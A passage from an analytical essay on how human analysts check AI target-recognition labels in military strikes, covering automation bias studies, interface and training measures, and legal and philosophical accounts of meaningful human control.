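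Now suppose the label came from the radar, and the explanation highlights a diffuse patch of speckle across the vehicle and the ground beside it. The analyst doesn't know how speckle from a launcher should differ from speckle from a lorry. Like the people who couldn't tell the age even with the wrinkles highlighted, she can't work out whether to trust the explanation by looking at the patch for longer. A radar specialist might recognise a bright line as the reflection from a long metal tube, so some people could check an explanation that is useless to others.

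Image resolution matters as much as the explanation. If the vehicle is only 40 pixels long, a hinge may be smaller than one pixel. The operator would then be as unable to check the patch over the tube as the radar speckle, even if the patch perfectly reflected the network's calculation.

The verification account would also explain why heat maps did worse than extended versions or other kinds of explanation in 19 of the 25 studies in Müller's review that compared them. Similar images from the data often helped people more than a heat map, and so did combinations that showed both where the network had found its evidence and what it had found there. A person can compare a vehicle with five pictures of launchers and look for differences, but a red patch gives them nothing to compare it with. The count of 19 probably overstates the advantage of the alternatives, because many of the studies came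 from researchers presenting a new method of their own. In one exception, Cau and colleagues' experiment, heat maps helped people more than examples did when the network was wrong but confident.

Some benefits of explanations have little to do with verifying a single answer. In two studies that Müller describes, people who were shown heat maps as feedback while learning to tell similar classes apart did better in a later test. Developers looking for faults also learn from many images at once. Fok and Weld's proposal is most convincing for the analyst's decision about whether to accept one label now.

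The source data in the Israeli experiment would pass the test if participants could check them against something they already knew or could look up. If a recommendation cites a vehicle's movements, for instance, an officer can check the drone footage from that day. But another reader of Schneier's post pointed out that people who see only some of a system's inputs can't tell what has been left out. An officer might see three accurate items of intelligence that support a strike, but not a fourth indicating that a family is in the building.

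## Can interface design and training improve operators' judgement?

Besides explaining a label, designers can show the analyst how often such labels are right, split a merged score back into its sources, or hide the label until she has formed her own view. Armies can also train her. Any of these measures might make her better at telling launchers from lorries, or might only make her more likely to reject labels. The Israeli personnel in the experiments that Schneier relays already tended to distrust software. With people like them, a measure that only adds suspicion could lead them to reject more correct launcher labels while catching few extra mistakes.

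### Telling operators how often the labels are right

A reliability figure tells the analyst how much contrary evidence she needs. Suppose that nine in ten "missile launcher" labels prove right in the conditions she is working in. The odds are then 9 to 1 in favour of the label before she looks at the vehicle, so what she sees must favour "something else" by more than 9 to 1 before rejection becomes the more probable answer. If only six in ten labels prove right, evidence of 1.5 to 1 is enough. A faint outline that might be a crane hook should change her answer in the second case but probably not in the first. (If hitting a lorry is worse than missing a launcher, she should reject on weaker evidence in both.)

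The figure has to describe labels like the one on her screen. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) gives a civilian example from Catalonia, where software called RisCanvi estimates whether prisoners will reoffend. Officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, yet only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend, a figure the software doesn't display. This doesn't prove that officials agree blindly, because the 3.2% also covers prisoners rated as low risk, for whom the software may be much more accurate. But an official considering a "high risk" rating needs to know how often that rating is right. The analyst likewise needs to know the share of launcher labels that are correct over towns, which may be far below the classifier's overall accuracy.

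People don't always use accuracy figures. The students in Dzindolet's experiment knew how accurate their contrast detector was, and it still misled them. But in a study by Kahn and colleagues, West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that an adviser, human or machine, had been extensively tested as when told it was still in testing. The description made almost no difference to comparable members of the public.

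In that experiment, however, the advice was randomly right or wrong under both descriptions, so the cadets gained nothing by paying attention to the descriptions. An operator who takes reliability figures seriously depends on whoever produced them. If a vendor measured 95% reliability over open desert, giving an analyst that figure when the system is used over a town could leave her worse off than giving her no figure.

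### Showing doubt, disagreement and sources

A score of 0.92 also combines different kinds of doubt. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (2022), an article from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, distinguishes four problems. The evidence about an object may be imprecise, the evidence may belong to a different object, two sources may conflict, or the object may be of a type missing from the system's list. The article argues that software has to convey such doubts to its user.

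Belief models can do this because they allow a source to leave part of its support undecided. Suppose the camera assigns 0.6 to "launcher" and leaves 0.4 undecided, while the radar assigns 0.5 to "truck" and leaves 0.5 undecided. Multiplying each pair gives:

| Camera | Radar | Product | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher, 0.6 | Undecided, 0.5 | 0.30 | Launcher |
| Undecided, 0.4 | Truck, 0.5 | 0.20 | Truck |
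| Undecided, 0.4 | Undecided, 0.5 | 0.20 | Still undecided |
| Launcher, 0.6 | Truck, 0.5 | 0.30 | Contradiction |

A common alternative hides the contradiction by discarding it and scaling up the rest, which raises "launcher" to 0.43. A transferable belief model keeps the contradiction, at 0.30. This could mean that one sensor is wrong or that the vehicle is neither a launcher nor a truck, and either is a good reason to look again. The multiplication still assumes that the sensors err independently.

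Displaying uncertainty may not be enough to change people's behaviour. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared several displays for a simulated AI. One display stated the AI's confidence whenever the AI was unsure, but people who used it did not perform significantly better than people who saw only an explanation. An analyst who sees a low score knows to be careful but not what to do next. A display reading "Camera: launcher. Radar: truck" at least directs her to two images.

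Trained operators may be good at judging the reliability of each source separately. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* describes a simulation in which experienced pilots monitored four drones for errors and chose one for a strike. An unreliable drone did not significantly reduce their trust in the reliable ones. However, the pilots could see which drone had erred. The analyst can see which sensor has erred only if the software keeps a separate result for each.

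### Judging before seeing the label

"Cognitive forcing" means interrupting quick, habitual decisions to make a person think. It began in fields such as medicine and aviation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gives examples such as checklists, pauses before a diagnosis, and a rule that doctors name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

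Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of delaying an AI's suggestions in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing them.

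| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing measures reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, but people using them still did much worse on those questions than people with no AI. The measures also did not improve overall accuracy. A quarter of the suggestions were wrong, so the averages imply that when the suggestion was correct, people found the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and about 72% without it. This drop offset nearly all of the gain on wrong suggestions.

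The three versions did not differ significantly, so this experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting. People also tended to do better on cases the AI got wrong when they liked and trusted the display less. An army that chooses its interface based on operators' preferences could therefore pick the wrong one.

Agudo and colleagues isolated the effect of judging before or after seeing an AI's assessment. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three defendants and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A supposed AI gave an assessment that matched the statements in two cases and contradicted them in the third. In the third case, 66% of the people who judged first answered correctly, compared with 37% of those who saw the assessment first.

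This difference may overstate the benefit of judging first, because the people who did so had not yet seen the AI's mistake. When they saw it and had to confirm or change it, only 43% chose the right answer, compared with 34% of those who had seen the AI's answer first, and the difference was not statistically significant. Seeing the AI's answer first helped when the AI was right, with 63% of that group judging both cases correctly, compared with 35% of those who judged alone.

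Professionals behaved differently. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. Those who recorded their own view first rarely revised it after seeing the AI's, and agreed with the AI less often than those who saw its view first, whether it was right or wrong. Because the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, seeing its view first improved their accuracy slightly, though accepting its mistakes reduced the gain. The order made little difference for life-threatening findings, and recording their own view first took no extra time.

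So laypeople abandoned correct answers, while experts stuck with their mistakes. Recording a first answer did little to improve the final one in either experiment, but it does show which labels a person and the classifier disagree about before either has influenced the other. The radiologists who judged first were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI, although that is when a colleague would help most. Software could refer these disagreements to a colleague automatically.

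In the earlier example of 200 labels, the analyst whose own view is right 80% of the time agrees with 144 right labels and four wrong ones, and disagrees with 36 right ones and 16 wrong ones. Suppose the 52 disagreements go to a second analyst, who has the full video and settles 95% of them correctly. The second analyst approves about 34 of the 36 correctly labelled launchers and about one of the 16 wrong labels. Together the two analysts approve about 178 right labels and five wrong ones, and the second examines only 52 vehicles. This works only if the second analyst doesn't simply side with the classifier.

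Designers should also make rejection as easy as approval. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions labelled as AI output when correcting them took extra effort. If an operator can approve a launcher as a target with one click but must write a reason to reject it, the interface favours approval.

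Holding operators accountable may also improve their judgement. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors, but not among students whom the experimenters held accountable. However, if army commanders investigate only wrong approvals, analysts will have a reason to reject correct labels.

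### Goals, reasoning and projections

The US Army Research Laboratory's Situation awareness–based Agent Transparency (SAT) model offers a broader plan for displays. Its first level covers a machine's goal and current action, its second the machine's reasons for that action, and its third the predicted outcome and how uncertain that is. A drone's display might show that the drone is searching the road for launchers, that it turned towards the warehouse because it detected a long vehicle, and that it will probably lose sight of the vehicle in two minutes.

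The model suits a drone better than a classifier, because a classifier has no plan to display. Its third level could still help the analyst if the software predicted which additional view would be most informative. With a message such as "A pass from the south would show the cab", she could gather her own evidence.

The evidence for such displays is moderately encouraging. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), greater transparency helped people use a machine's advice correctly. But the U.S. Army's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* reports that conclusion from a study by the same laboratory. Both findings can be true, since knowing a robot's reasons doesn't undo its errors. Puscas adds that dashboards meant to make AI transparent also complicate the interaction, which can weaken the control they were supposed to support.

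### A better screen for the launcher

In the invented case, a better display would first show only the image and video and ask the analyst to choose "launcher", "something else" or "can't tell". It might then show the following:

| Present screen | Better screen |
|---|---|
| Missile launcher, 0.92 | Camera: launcher 0.92, truck 0.06, crane 0.02. Earlier frames: crane |
| One time for the whole track | Camera image 14 seconds old. Radar image 20 minutes old, may show another vehicle |
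| No test record | In this district, 6 of 50 checked launcher labels with similar scores proved right |
| No list of gaps | Not in the training data: drilling rigs, long civilian lorries |
| Nothing below the threshold | Possible second launcher two streets away, 0.48 |

The record of checked labels is probably the most valuable line. It gives her a local estimate of 12%, close to the 10% that came from assuming one launcher per 100 vehicles, and she needs no formula to use it. With only fifty checks, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 24%, but even 24% is far below 0.92.

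Someone has to collect that record, by sending a drone closer or waiting until the vehicle moves, and keep a separate one for each district and season. The screen is also too crowded for an operator with ten seconds per label. If she has time to read only one line, it should be the one about the 50 labels.

### What the West Point comparison shows

The most direct military evidence about training comes from a study by Kahn and colleagues. In May 2025, they gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, the aircraft task from the earlier nine-country experiment. They compared the cadets with 702 people from that experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

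The main comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a guide to wing and tail shapes. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on an algorithm's advice in 3.9% of these rounds and the public in 9.0%, counting rounds in which the advice was correct. In rounds with wrong advice, the estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, adjusted for age, sex, AI background, beliefs about AI and practice scores.

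Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%. They infer that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them more open to good advice. That inference is uncertain because the figures may not show how often either group refused a useful correction. "Following" advice meant switching to it, and the totals of 516 and 1,592 rounds are about what one would expect from all the easier rounds with an algorithm's advice. The totals therefore appear to include rounds in which the algorithm agreed with a correct first answer. In those rounds, a cadet who kept her correct answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

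West Point teaches all its cadets the basics of AI and of working with it, alongside military technology and decision-making. Its theme for the 2024–25 academic year was "The Human and the Machine". The cadets scored nearly twice as high as the public on knowledge of AI. They were more excited about it and more worried about its dangers. On balance, the cadets disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the public agreed.

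The lessons may not explain the result, because the cadets and the public differed in many other ways, although Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) credits the training in its headline. The cadets had chosen a military career and won a place at a selective academy. They correctly identified 77% of the practice aircraft, while the public identified 52%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing, and so had good reason to take advice. The public also answered in 2022, mostly before ChatGPT came out, and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey.

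Statistical adjustment can't remove all of this, partly because five practice rounds measure skill only crudely. After the analysis accounted for people's group, those with more AI background were no less likely to follow wrong advice, which counts against the idea that AI lessons explain the gap.

Other explanations fit about as well. In *Leading the Convoy*, a larger share of military participants than of undergraduates relied on their own choice of route rather than a decision aid's recommendation, so soldiers may be more self-reliant in general. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker automation bias in studies where experts did tasks from their own jobs. Cadets may also have tried harder because they expect to use such systems in war. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove that training caused the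 difference, and Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". A fairer test would randomly assign cadets to take the AI course before or after the experiment.

### Practising with faults, and without the machine

Greitzer and Andrews (2008) argue in their research agenda, *Training Strategies to Mitigate Expectancy-Induced Response Bias in Combat Identification*, that training has to counter the effects of expectation as well as teach skills. An analyst who has seen 300 correct labels over farmland expects the next one to be correct too.

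Instructors can disrupt that expectation by adding deliberately wrong labels, much as airport software inserts images of fictional weapons into the X-rays of real bags. If the analyst would normally see two wrong labels in a shift of 200, ten planted ones give her much more practice. Instructors can also measure her performance, because they know the right answers. Catching seven of ten is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%, while catching 70 of 100 over several weeks narrows the range to roughly 60% to 79%.

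Planted errors have to resemble the classifier's real ones. If instructors swap labels at random, analysts will learn to catch obvious errors, such as a bus labelled "tank", but still approve plausible ones, such as a drilling rig labelled "missile launcher". Analysts may also start rejecting correct labels, so instructors need to count those rejections too. In live operations, the software must remove every planted label before it reaches the people who choose weapons, so replaying old missions is safer.

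The content of feedback matters. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice*, feedback on people's trust neither helped them use the advice more accurately nor added to the benefit of transparency. Telling the analyst that she trusts the classifier too much doesn't teach her what a drilling rig looks like, but showing her the rig from the other side might.

Using a classifier every day could also erode the skill the operator needs to check it. Suppose her unaided accuracy falls from 80% to 65% because she seldom identifies vehicles herself. On the 200 labels, she would then approve seven wrong ones instead of four and reject 63 real launchers instead of 36. A commander might respond by telling her to trust the software more, which would give her even less practice.

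Regular practice without the classifier is the remedy most likely to work. *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence* (Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff) recommends that analysts spot-check imagery without AI cues, because this is the only way to find targets the AI has missed. These checks would also maintain the analysts' own skills. Christianson, Cooke and Herdt, two of whom are serving US officers, argue in *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* (2023) that armed forces should treat AI operators like aircrew, who train and are evaluated throughout the year.

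### When the software changes

Updating a classifier can make an analyst's knowledge of its mistakes out of date. Suppose an old version makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 labels. Eighty involve crane lorries, which the analyst has learned to recognise, so she catches 72 of them. The other 20 involve unfamiliar vehicles and she catches four, leaving 24 mistakes. An update cuts the total to 60, but only ten involve crane lorries and 50 involve fuel tankers, which are unfamiliar to her. If she still catches nine in ten of the crane-lorry mistakes and one in five of the others, 41 mistakes remain, so the analyst and classifier together perform worse even though the classifier has improved.

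Christianson and colleagues draw a similar warning from the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing added flight-control software to make the aircraft handle like older 737s, which avoided the cost of extensive new pilot training. When a faulty sensor caused the software to push the nose down repeatedly, pilots on two flights could not regain control, and everyone on board died. The software was not AI, but Boeing had assumed that pilots did not need to learn much about a change they were not meant to notice.

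Each update should therefore come with examples of the new mistakes, and analysts should practise on them before approving live labels. Puscas points out that systems which continue to learn in use need additional training methods. If the weights change every night, analysts can't be retrained for each version, so an army may have to release updates in batches.

### Paying for scrutiny with time

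Many of these measures take time, and armed forces often buy classifiers to save time. Lowrance and colleagues describe human inspection as a bottleneck in a large war, where satellites and software could quickly produce thousands of possible targets. They propose a controller based on fuzzy logic, which applies rules to graded values such as "fairly confident". It would weigh the classifier's confidence against the commander's tolerance for risk and let some detections go forward without an analyst's inspection, though a person would still authorise every attack.

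This would save the most time where the scores are trustworthy, but Lowrance and colleagues themselves warn that classifiers are likely to make mistakes in unfamiliar conditions. If the controller treated a score of 0.92 as high, it would skip inspection of the vehicle by the warehouse, although about nine in ten such labels there are wrong. The officer who authorises the attack might then be the first person to examine the vehicle, even though that stage is designed for other questions. The controller would be safer if it also compared the scene with the classifier's test record.

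Evidence on time pressure is mixed. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports the effect in its title, while *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, calls the role of time limits in automation bias ambiguous. The face-matching paper also cites an experiment in which people working without a machine were right about 60% of the time after seeing faces for 0.2 seconds, and nearly 90% after two seconds. Removing the limit brought no clear further gain.

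Making an analyst wait before each approval is therefore a poor use of her time. A 30-second wait on each of 200 labels would take 100 minutes, whether or not she looked at the vehicles. She could meet a cap on approvals per hour by approving labels quickly and then waiting. Checking that she has looked seems better. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) had people uncover X-ray images with a mouse, which recorded how much of each image they examined before deciding. A targeting display could similarly require her to open the video before the approval button works.

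Adding analysts can also give them more time for each check without slowing the process much. If a classifier produces 1,000 detections an hour and each takes 40 seconds to check, about 11 analysts can keep up. At five minutes each, about 83 are needed. Kahn and colleagues relay a claim that a US Army corps using Maven needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell that had over 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. An army that saved that much labour could put 100 people on the work and still cut the cell's staff by 95%.

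The acceptable delay depends on how often the labels are wrong. Suppose a five-minute check catches 90% of wrong labels and rejects no real launchers, but 5% of launchers drive away in the meantime. If nine in ten labels are wrong, checking 100 prevents 81 attacks on the wrong vehicle and lets an average of 0.5 launchers escape. If nine in ten are right, it prevents nine such attacks and lets an average of 4.5 launchers escape. A commander might reasonably want a faster check over the farmland, but would struggle to justify one in the town.

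## How much understanding does meaningful human control require?

A local record of checked labels or an hour of video would help the analyst judge the vehicle, but she still would not know why the classifier labelled it "missile launcher". Writers on meaningful human control disagree about whether that matters. Some hold that she must understand each output, some that knowing the system's limits is enough, and some that only error rates matter. Others think the question should be about the whole organisation around her. The legal duty of attackers to verify their targets is a common starting point for all of them.

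### The duty to verify, and a label that can't answer questions

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to "do everything feasible to verify" that a target is not civilian. States commonly take "feasible" to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances at the time. In case of doubt, attackers must treat a person as a civilian and must presume that a normally civilian object, such as a house or school, is not in military use. The Red Cross's study of customary law lists the duty to verify as a customary rule, which would make it binding on states outside the treaty too, such as the United States.

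The duty concerns the vehicle, and its wording doesn't require anyone to explain a label. But a label is awkward evidence because the analyst can't question it. If a scout reports a launcher by a warehouse, an officer can ask how far away he is and whether he can see the cab. If he answers "only the tube, through some trees", his report is less convincing. Running the classifier on the same image again produces the same score of 0.92. The analyst therefore has to judge the label's reliability from other sources, such as the video, a second sensor or the record of similar labels.

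How much checking is feasible depends on the situation. If the vehicle seems likely to stay all afternoon, flying the drone round to the other side takes a few minutes, which would be hard to call infeasible. If a launcher in the area has just fired and may fire again, the law requires less checking. But urgency doesn't make the label more accurate, and the chance that this vehicle is a launcher stays at about 10% until she learns something new.

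The law does not say how sure the operator must be. A related rule bans attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective, and Hughes found no guidance in the treaty's commentary or in case law on how much confidence that rule requires. Confidence of 10% would surely be too low, and the 51% the operator could reach by looking for a hinge and hydraulic arms would probably be too low as well. Whether 90% would be enough is debatable.

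The analyst may also have a legal duty. Hughes notes that the British military manual extends the duty of precaution to everyone with discretion over an attack, and the analyst arguably has some, since her rejection would probably stop the attack. William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, writes in the Lieber Institute essay that commanders may assume that a system their state has issued is lawful to use within its stated limits. That assumption covers the decision to use the classifier but not whether its labels are correct. Similarly, an infantry officer can assume that an army rifle is a lawful weapon, but not that everyone in its sights is a combatant.

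### Must the operator understand each output?

Hughes's objection to deep learning can be put as an argument about verification. To verify a target, a person has to weigh the reasons for thinking it is military, including the basis for the classifier's output if a classifier proposed the target. In a deep network that basis is largely hidden, so operators, commanders and the officials who review new weapons can't fully carry out their legal duties. Hughes's conclusion covers only fully autonomous weapons, but the reasoning would also apply to an analyst who is given only a label.

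Article 36's *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability* supports a legal requirement along these lines. The group expects such a requirement to rule out some kinds of system, give weapons reviewers something definite to examine, and make it easier to judge how armies use the systems that remain legal.

The weak point is the premise that the classifier's reasons are part of the case for the label. Verification requires reasons to believe something about the vehicle, and the classifier's own reasons may be unnecessary for this and may also be no help. An analyst who watches a crew raise the tube to the vertical has good reasons to think the vehicle is a launcher, and they would be just as good if the label had come from a coin toss. A faithful explanation of the classifier's label, such as "long cylinder on the bed", would fit the lorry with the drainage pipe equally well.

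Hughes's side has a good reply for cases where the classifier's label is the only evidence. An army might buy a radar classifier because it finds launchers in speckle that no person can interpret. If a commander attacks based only on such a label, nobody has examined any reason for the attack. But a critic could accept this and conclude only that the army should respond to the label by sending a drone for a closer look before it attacks.

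### Is it enough to know the system's limits?

A less demanding answer is that operators must be able to predict what a weapon will do, because controlling it means bringing about the effects they intend and avoiding others. To make such predictions, they need to understand the system's limits. Customs officers rely on sniffer dogs in this way. They know from tests how often a dog is right and don't need to know what it smelled, although they check its alert by opening the suitcase before they arrest the owner.

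Holland Michel's report for UNIDIR comes closest to this position. It examines what levels of predictability and understandability are appropriate for a given use. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, summarise its finding that neither quality is fixed, because both depend on the user's ability to understand the system and on the surroundings. The same classifier could be predictable for an experienced analyst over farmland and unpredictable for a newcomer over a town. They also say that people need to understand after an attack why the system behaved as it did, so reasons still matter, though investigators may have weeks to find them and the analyst has only ten seconds.

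Other sources also put knowledge of the system first. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* bases control on knowing the weapon and the situation around the target. It lists three ways to fall short: not knowing the system, trusting it too much, and not being aware enough of the surroundings. Article 36 has argued in a podcast that states should prohibit systems too unpredictable for people to make legal decisions about them.

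An error rate describes a group of labels, but the duty to verify applies to each target. If 95% of launcher labels over the farmland are right, a commander who attacks 100 labelled vehicles can foresee about five mistakes, but that forecast doesn't verify any individual vehicle. Testing may also have missed some of the classifier's limits, as Spazian and colleagues warn.

Defenders of this answer can reply that the law requires feasible checks rather than certainty, and that human observers make mistakes too. An analyst who knows the limits can tell which labels need a closer look and when she can't trust them at all. This reply is persuasive if she then takes that closer look where she can, but much less so if it is used to justify skipping it.

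### What if people are black boxes too?

In *I, Black Box*, Kovite (2019), a lawyer at the American Red Cross and an officer in the US Army reserve, questions whether human decisions are any easier to explain, drawing on psychology experiments. In one, people who had memorised the word pair "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as others to name Tide when asked for a laundry detergent. None of them mentioned the words when explaining their choice, and they instead gave reasons such as their mother using Tide. In another, people chose the more attractive of two women from photographs, and the experimenter sometimes secretly swapped the pictures. People noticed only 25% of the swaps, and those who missed one readily explained a choice they hadn't made.

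If soldiers' explanations can be equally unreliable, demanding true reasons from a classifier holds it to a standard that soldiers don't meet. Kovite gives an example from Afghanistan in 2011, when American soldiers called in an air attack on what looked like armed men building a fighting position. They were actually girls cutting grass with sickles. The soldiers had come under attack in that area every day of the previous week, which Kovite thinks influenced what they saw. Kovite also suggests that a well-designed algorithm could have avoided the mistake, but this is a guess, because training data may lack scenes like girls carrying grass in their headscarves.

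Kovite does not dismiss explanations, and hopes that explainable AI will become more transparent than people and therefore easier to correct. The philosopher Davidovic (2022), in *What’s Wrong with Wanting a “Human in the Loop”?*, puts more weight on results. Davidovic argues that if a system works better without a person approving each target, safety can't be the reason to keep the person. Davidovic also sees no moral difference between picking out one target and describing a type of target within an area, as long as the information is equally good.

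Davidovic adds that approval can be an illusion even when the operator has plenty of time and a good explanation. Developers test a weapon together with its operators, and if the combination performs badly, they often change the display. Suppose testers keep distrusting correct labels when the target is next to something that looks like a school bus but isn't. The developers remove the misleading detail, the testers agree with the classifier more often, and the results improve. The operator still approves each target, but the designers have adjusted the screen until she agrees. This is a good reason not to treat approval as proof of control. The improved results also warrant caution, because the same change could hide a real school bus.

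Boothby's essay contains two objections to relying on results alone. First, a system may give the right answers in tests for the wrong reasons and later go disastrously wrong, as could happen with the radar classifiers that recognised vehicles by the ground around them. Second, when people make mistakes, others can find out what went wrong and learn from it, which may be impossible with AI. Kovite's experiments weaken the second objection, since lessons based on reasons people invent may be wrong too. Engineers who have kept the image can also run it through the classifier a thousand times, changing one detail each time, which nobody can do with a soldier's decision.

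Whether human review improves the results can also depend on where the classifier is used. Suppose again that the analyst judges 80% of vehicles correctly and that her errors are unrelated to the classifier's. The table shows how her review affects 200 labels.

| | Farmland, 180 labels right | Town, 20 labels right |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on wrong vehicles that she prevents | 16 | 144 |
| Real launchers that she rejects | 36 | 4 |

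If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, she should be removed over the farmland and kept over the town. If hitting a wrong vehicle is more than 2.25 times as bad as missing a launcher (36 divided by 16), she should stay in both places. An army can't apply Davidovic's test without knowing how often the labels are right where it is fighting, so even this position requires someone to understand the system's limits.

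### Can an organisation understand what no single person does?

Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, argues that the debate concentrates too much on the weapon and the moment of attack. She draws on NATO doctrine and on interviews and conversations with more than 50 military practitioners. Political leaders first set broad aims and approve categories of target. Military staff then go through six phases: they define objectives, select and prioritise targets, match each target with a suitable means, assign forces, carry out the mission and assess the result. People exercise control in every phase, and each decision limits the ones after it.

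On this view, no one person has to understand everything. A test engineer can know the classifier's weaknesses, a legal adviser the law and an intelligence officer the local traffic, as long as their knowledge is combined before an attack. Ekelhof also warns that programs which only filter or label data can affect the choice of targets as much as a weapon does, or more. One of her examples is an American intelligence project to find mobile missile launchers and alert analysts when one moves into a threatening posture. If the software misses a launcher, analysts may never get to make a decision about it.

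Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, object to placing control mainly at the planning stage, an approach the Dutch government has advocated. They accept that it can work for targets that planners have identified and mapped in advance, but it helps little with targets that turn up during an operation, as the vehicle by the warehouse did, and it can't protect civilians who arrive after launch.

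Ekelhof notes that urgent targets go through the same steps, only faster. But a faster process leaves people less time to share what they know. In the invented case, the developers know that the training data contained no long civilian lorries, and an intelligence officer knows that such lorries are common in the region. If neither tells the analyst, the organisation may attack a lorry even though its staff had the facts needed to avoid doing so.

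Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, want to replace the idea of control altogether. They think the word wrongly implies a person micromanaging a simple machine. Many Western armies practise "mission command", in which a commander sets the aim and the acceptable risk and trusts subordinates to choose the method. Comparing a machine to a subordinate suits a robot with a mission better than a classifier. A lieutenant who finds a school where the order mentioned a barracks can report that the order no longer makes sense, but a classifier can only output one of its labels. Trust in the classifier would have to come from its test record, so the commander would again need to know its limits.

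### Two conditions: tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, try to define control before asking who should have it. They build on a theory by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, which holds that people are responsible for an action if the way they decided on it responds to reasons and is their own. For example, someone whose phobia keeps them from going outside to help an injured person may see the reason to help but be unable to act on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory from a single mind to people and machines acting together.

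Their "tracking" condition requires the whole system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. They explain it with a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It gave good results, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Their test for such a classifier can be adapted to launchers:

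- When it is shown a launcher, it outputs "missile launcher".
- If it were shown something else, in many different settings, it would not output "missile launcher".
- If it were shown a launcher in many different settings, it would still output "missile launcher".

A classifier that relies on concrete fails the second requirement when a lorry parks on concrete, and may fail the third when a launcher parks in mud. But the condition applies to the people and the software together. If the analyst reliably rejects the lorries, the analyst and classifier together may track the relevant facts even though the classifier alone doesn't.

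The "tracing" condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects. Suppose the programmers know the classifier's limits but think the commander is responsible for its use, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the classifier. No one then meets both requirements, so the system is not under meaningful human control.

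Neither condition requires the analyst to explain a label, or even requires a person to approve every attack. But designers must make it reasonably easy for users to check whether the system lets them do what they ought to do. Meeting both conditions doesn't guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon to kill civilians can meet both and is plainly to blame.

The main difficulty is that the conditions don't settle how much is enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that people may have to set a reasonable threshold for reliability, which will vary with the purpose, but they don't propose one. The tracing condition also sets a low bar by requiring only "at least one person". An engineer who understood the classifier perfectly and accepted full responsibility could meet it while analysts approved one lorry after another. Only the tracking condition would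 rule that out, so most of the disagreement is then about how well a system must track.

### The operator as a fail-safe

Amoroso and Tamburrini give human control three roles. It must stop a malfunction from turning into an unlawful attack, make sure someone can be held to account, and leave decisions about people's lives, bodies and property to a moral agent. The first, the fail-safe role, demands the most understanding from an operator, because she can stop a wrong attack only if she recognises that something is wrong. Experiments show that people often fail to recognise this.

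Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore want operators to have training in the system's limits, access to its sources of information in a form they can interpret, and an account of why it suggests a particular action. They acknowledged in 2019 that deep networks mostly couldn't provide such an account, and concluded that weapons without one are incompatible with meaningful human control. They also adapted a scale of five levels from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey and proposed when each should be allowed:

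| Level | Division of work | When allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Normally |
| 2 | Software suggests several targets and a person chooses | Normally |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | For targets planned in advance, or in places without civilians |
| 4 | Software selects and attacks, and a person can stop it | To defend occupied sites and vehicles, for example against incoming missiles |
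| 5 | Software selects and attacks with no one involved after activation | Never |

The rules for levels 3 and 4 are exceptions that states would have to agree on. *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics, explains that level 4 calls for caution because operators tend to overlook ambiguity and suppress their doubts when an attack goes ahead unless someone stops it in time.

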